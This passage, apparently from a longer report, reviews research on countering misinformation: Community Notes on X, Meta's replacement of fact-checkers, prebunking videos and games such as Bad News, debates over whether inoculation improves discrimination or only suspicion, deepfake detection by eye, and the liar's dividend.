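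The automated system found about 70% of the known matching posts. In a separate test, 73% of the matches it proposed were correct, so about a quarter of the posts it matched would have received a note that didn't apply. That error rate is too high for a platform to attach notes without a human check, but the system could give raters a much shorter list of posts to review.

### Meta's change from fact-checkers to notes

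In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its independent fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with user-written notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tested similar systems.

The results from X can't show whether Meta's decision reduced or increased the spread of false posts. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that had notes with posts that had none, while Meta replaced professional fact-checks with notes. Professional fact-checking is expensive and struggles to keep up with the volume of posts, so notes could reach more of them. But Meta used to show a post to fewer people after fact-checkers rated it false, and it chose not to do the same for posts with notes. This could be a considerable loss, because notes on X reduced views much less than they reduced reposts.

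Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the change that would settle the matter. Meta could randomly assign some disputed posts to professional fact-checkers and others to notes, then compare how many people saw the posts in each group and what they believed afterwards. A count of published notes would measure only how active the volunteers were.

### Why a correction doesn't repair an intimate deepfake

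Labels and notes correct false beliefs, but the Minneapolis case showed that an intimate deepfake can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake. A label might still stop an employer from thinking a woman had posed for a picture. That protection may be incomplete if people respond as they did to Carter's confession, although these experiments didn't test sexual images.

Community Notes would expose the woman to more strangers, because volunteers would have to look at the picture and rate the proposed wording before X could display a note. The typical wait of 15 hours or more would give other users time to copy the picture, and a very late note could bring it new viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude from their experiments that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. For political videos, that proposal raises hard questions about satire and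 free speech, but someone who never agreed to appear in a sexual image has a much stronger claim to have it taken down.

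## Prebunking as protection against misinformation

A Community Note typically appears many hours after a false post, when most of the reposting is over. Prebunking avoids this delay by warning people before they see the post. But whoever writes the warning has to guess what people will need to recognise, and the audience has to remember the warning.

### William McGuire's vaccine analogy

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s. He proposed that people can build up resistance to arguments against their beliefs by first meeting weaker versions of them, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to make the body produce antibodies against the real one. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the usual method, in which a message warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then presents the misleading argument in a weakened form and refutes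 it.

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested prebunking against a petition that wrongly suggests scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Among people who read only the petition, the average estimate of how many scientists agree fell from 84.3% to 79.5%. Another group read a message that warned them about such claims and refuted them before they read the petition. Their average estimate rose from 84.7% to 92.1%.

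A message like this protects against one falsehood, so its writer has to know the falsehood in advance. More recent campaigns therefore teach people to spot techniques common to many false stories, such as frightening language or scapegoating.

### Five videos and a test on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of this broader approach, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. With Jigsaw, a unit of Google, they made five videos of about 90 seconds. Each covered one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (which offer only two options when there are more), scapegoating or personal attacks. The videos used humorous, non-political examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*, to avoid making viewers defensive.

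In six randomised experiments, nearly 6,500 Americans watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique while others covered the same subject neutrally. The videos made people 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations better at telling which posts used the technique. An improvement of 0.5 would move a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 69th percentile.

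The effects were smaller on questions closer to what people believe and do. The videos improved judgements of which posts were trustworthy by 0.10 to 0.44 standard deviations, and decisions about which posts to share by 0.10 to 0.34. Some of the smallest effects were not statistically significant. The sharing results are based on what people said they would share.

For the YouTube test, the researchers showed two of the videos as advertisements to American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of them a headline and asked which technique it contained, with four possible answers. One headline claimed that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing. A comparison group that had not seen the videos received the same questions. In total, 22,632 people answered.

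People who had watched a video recognised the technique about 5% more often on average. The standardised effect was 0.09, which corresponds to at most 4.5 percentage points, slightly less than the commonly cited five. The effect was also just below 0.10, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The video on false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one on emotional language (0.05).

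The comparison may slightly overstate the videos' effect. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so those who kept watching may have been more attentive than the comparison group, which the researchers matched on demographics. A correct answer shows only that someone recognised a technique when asked. A person can notice that a headline about stuffed ballot boxes is emotional and still believe it or share it. YouTube does not release data on what people watch, so the researchers could not check whether behaviour changed.

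All six test headlines also used a manipulation technique. Someone who had simply become suspicious of every headline might have scored better too.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell false headlines from true ones. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "false" or "true" whatever the headline. Suppose someone judges 100 false and 100 true headlines before a prebunking course, and then improves in one of two ways.

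| | Before | After: better discrimination | After: more suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines rejected | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| True headlines rejected | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 140 | 155 | 141 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.10 | 1.52 | 1.09 |

A study that counted only false headlines would report the same improvement in both cases, from 60 to 75. But the suspicious reader has gained almost nothing, because they now also reject 14 more true headlines.

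*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) argues that this is mostly what happened in research on two online games. In *Bad News*, played more than a million times, the player gathers followers by spreading invented stories using six manipulation techniques. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19, backed by the British government and the World Health Organization. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five published papers on these games. They measured discrimination as the chance that a player rates a random true item as more reliable than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

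Among 13,564 people who played *Bad News*, the score for telling true items from false ones rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Measured in standard deviations, their shift towards calling everything false was more than twice as large as this improvement (0.40 against 0.17). In a smaller experiment, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while participants clearly became more suspicious. In one test of *Go Viral!*, players did improve, from 0.86 to 0.89, but people who had not played also improved, from 0.84 to 0.86.

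Extra suspicion can be harmful. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may do more harm than someone who believes a silly rumour about phone masts. The John Templeton Foundation describes work by psychologists who found that people's biases already lead them to doubt true claims more often than to accept false ones.

### The reply from inoculation researchers

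*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious or more gullible overall.

This is a much larger body of data than the critics used, but it may share a weakness. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If they all used false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, pooling them would not remove the problem. Stafford also mentions a 2024 experiment by other researchers, which found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones. The critics have since tested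 *Bad News* themselves, using Indian headlines, and again found no evidence that it improved this ability (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025, *Re-examining the bad news game*).

The choice of test items probably explains part of the disagreement. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a general rise in suspicion can be mistaken for better judgement if the false items look believable and the true ones look doubtful. The proportion of false items also mattered in one earlier experiment, where players of *Bad News* rated true items as more reliable when the test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also suggests that some of the added scepticism may come from how researchers design the tests.

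The way researchers calculate discrimination can also mislead. Many, including Roozenbeek and colleagues, subtract the average rating of one kind of post from that of the other. Higham warns that this difference can grow when people merely become more suspicious. For example, if a reader goes from rejecting 30 of 100 false headlines and 5 of 100 true ones to rejecting 60 and 20, the gap widens from 25 to 40, but their d′ stays at about 1.1.

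The criticism that prebunking makes people more suspicious in general seems weaker for the videos than for the games. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) showed 50-second videos to people aged 45 and over, in surveys with 19,735 participants. The video on scapegoating made people rate scapegoating posts as more manipulative, by 0.11 standard deviations, but hardly changed their ratings of neutral posts (0.02). The other videos had no significant effect on ratings of neutral posts either. Some of the researchers work for Google or for Moonshot, which helped make the videos, though they published their plans and data.

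Being good at telling these posts apart is different from knowing what is true, because most of them differ in style, and a false story can be told calmly. The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly copied the sober style of a national broadcaster, so a lesson on frightening language would have given viewers little reason to doubt it.

### How quickly people forget

Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month after they read a text, played a game or watched a video. Some received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

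| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and then faded more slowly, resembling an ordinary forgetting curve. The best predictor of whether the lesson still worked was how much of it people remembered. The effect may have lasted because the text concerned one specific claim, which is easier to remember and recognise than a general technique.

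Estimates of how long the video's effect lasts vary. The effect was still clear after 29 days in the experiment shown here, but according to the paper's own discussion, video effects disappear within two weeks. Later work by some of the same researchers cites a study in which this video's effect faded within 48 hours. Testing people straight after they watch may itself help them remember, and ordinary viewers of an advertisement aren't tested.

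Only one type of booster did much in the video experiment, although Maertens and colleagues are enthusiastic about boosters. A second video that reminded people how to spot emotional manipulation raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44, compared with 0.23 without a booster. Showing the original video again gave 0.25, and a video that only repeated the warning gave 0.26. For the text, the boosted group did better than the group that read it once, but the difference could have been chance. To have a lasting effect, a campaign should therefore probably remind people of the content and spend little time repeating the warning.

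### Tests in real and simulated feeds

People on social media have to apply the lesson unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether they do. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one, and then kept scrolling.

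The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one experiment, by 0.16 standard deviations. The feed in that experiment contained only invented posts designed to test emotional manipulation. The effect on sharing disappeared when Wang and colleagues mixed in invented posts that used other techniques, and it was also absent in two experiments with real posts. Emotional language in real posts is often harmless, so viewers who understood the video might reasonably have kept sharing such posts, but that doesn't explain why the effect disappeared with the mixed invented posts.

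An earlier British experiment had a better result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues showed 2,430 people real misinformation in a simulated feed, and found that inoculation reduced engagement with it more than "false" tags did (*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, 2023). The benefit may depend a good deal on how closely the lesson matches the posts people see afterwards.

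*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) tested prebunking on the real Twitter, now X, using advertisements aimed at lists of 967,640 accounts. Half of the lists were for the emotional-language video and half for a video about children's learning. The researchers found no meaningful change in what people posted or reposted. In the first of the two campaigns, 0.47% of posts with links pointed to unreliable news sites in each group.

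This null result is weak evidence about the video's effect, because only about 7.5% of the people on the lists saw an advertisement. Twitter targeted a random 30% of uploaded accounts to protect privacy, and about a quarter of those saw a video. If the video cut links to unreliable sites by a fifth among people who saw it, the rate for the whole group would fall only from 0.47% to about 0.463%, a change that ordinary variation could easily hide. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) also found that comparing different time windows could produce significant effects in opposite directions, which is a good reason to distrust field studies that choose the window afterwards.

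The largest prebunking campaign so far reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the European elections of June 2024. Google's surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%, according to Biddlestone and colleagues. They suggest that this is equivalent to about 9% in a laboratory, but 1.53% is the more useful number because voters saw the videos outside a laboratory. In the researchers' own later surveys, the effects were also small, at 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, and 20-second videos worked less consistently than 50-second ones.

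An Instagram campaign in Britain seems to have done far better. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes how users aged 18 to 34 were shown a 19-second video with a fake headline linking yoga to cancer. Later, 59.6% of those who had watched at least half of the video correctly identified emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. The gap of 21 percentage points remained five months later.

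Several features of the test make it hard to believe that the video caused a difference that large. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, each poll had a single headline with two possible answers, and about 1% of users responded. The researchers had to target 188,137 control users to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 viewers of the video to get the same number. The viewers who answered may therefore have been unusually interested people. If they were already better at such questions, the gap would last for five months without anyone remembering the video. Control users also scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so the headline or the answers may have been confusing.

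### What a small gain is worth across a large audience

A small effect can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. The YouTube test cost about $0.05 per view, or $50,000 for a million views. With a gain of 4.5 percentage points, 45,000 more people would recognise the technique the next day, at about $1.11 each. If the 1.53% found in the European campaign means percentage points, the gain would be 15,300 people, at about $3.27 each.

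Prices differ partly because companies count different things. The Instagram video cost $8.25 per thousand impressions, or less than a cent each, but an impression is counted even if the person scrolls past. The two Twitter campaigns cost about $0.11 per video view, including both prebunking and control videos.

The public wants the campaign to keep people from being deceived, and it does that for fewer people than pass a quiz. If 5% of the 45,000 met a false post using the technique before they forgot the lesson, and a quarter of those rejected it only because of the video, the campaign would have protected about 560 people, at roughly $89 each. Both percentages are guesses, and the number protected would change in proportion to either. This is a much more modest claim than "millions inoculated", though the campaign might still be good value before a close election or during an epidemic.

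### Spotting a deepfake by eye

None of the videos described so far teaches people to find visual flaws in AI-generated content. Many media-literacy campaigns do, advising people to look at hands, teeth or shadows, but the evidence for relying on people's eyes is poor. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people did about as well as chance.

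The researchers last searched for studies in October 2024, so none of the fakes came from 2025 or 2026 generators. Newer generators make fewer visible errors, and people are unlikely to have become better at spotting them. A tip about misshapen hands can backfire once generators draw hands correctly, because a viewer may take normal hands as evidence that a picture is real.

Training people to spot deepfakes helps somewhat. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, considerably higher than in the others, but they warn against overstating the practical benefit. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) found mixed results across a range of such attempts. People's performance also depended on their analytical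 thinking, the quality of the fake and their familiarity with the person shown.

An accuracy of 62.2% is of little use in an ordinary feed, where most videos are real. If 50 of 1,000 videos are deepfakes and a trained viewer judges both real and fake videos correctly 62.2% of the time, the viewer would catch about 31 deepfakes. The viewer would also call about 359 real videos fake, so only 8% of the videos they flagged would be deepfakes.

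Warning voters about a likely false story may be more useful than warning them about how fake videos look. Before polling day, an election authority could announce that fake reports of a candidate's withdrawal are likely and say where it would publish a real one. This is close to McGuire's original method, and the advice works however realistic the fake is. It is also consistent with the finding that people remember specific warnings longer than general ones, although researchers would still need to test it on deepfakes.

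### The liar's dividend

Gazis and colleagues warn that as people learn about deepfakes, they may gradually lose trust in recordings as evidence. Public figures can exploit this doubt by calling a genuine recording fake, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend.

The tactic works because a denial is easy to make and hard to disprove. Voters learn very little from the denial, since an honest politician would call a fake recording fake and a dishonest one can say the same about a genuine recording. They can't reliably judge the recording by eye either, so they have to rely on how common they think deepfakes are. A voter who believes that 1 in 100 incriminating videos is fake will probably dismiss the denial, while one who believes it is 40 in 100 has a reason to hesitate.

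Falsely calling a real video fake can persuade people, as it did when Clark and Lewandowsky labelled a real confession video a deepfake. Their warning came from a source that seemed neutral, and voters might give less weight to the same claim from the accused politician, but the politician's loyal supporters would like to believe it.

This makes campaigns about deepfakes riskier than campaigns about scapegoating or false dichotomies. An advertisement that tells people "you can't trust what you see" makes them think fakes are more common without helping them identify one. Clark and Lewandowsky's generic warning had much the same drawback. Anyone planning such a campaign should also measure how many genuine recordings people stop believing after seeing it. A safer message would tell viewers how to confirm that a recording is real, for example by finding the full version from a known source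 or checking for a camera's Content Credentials.
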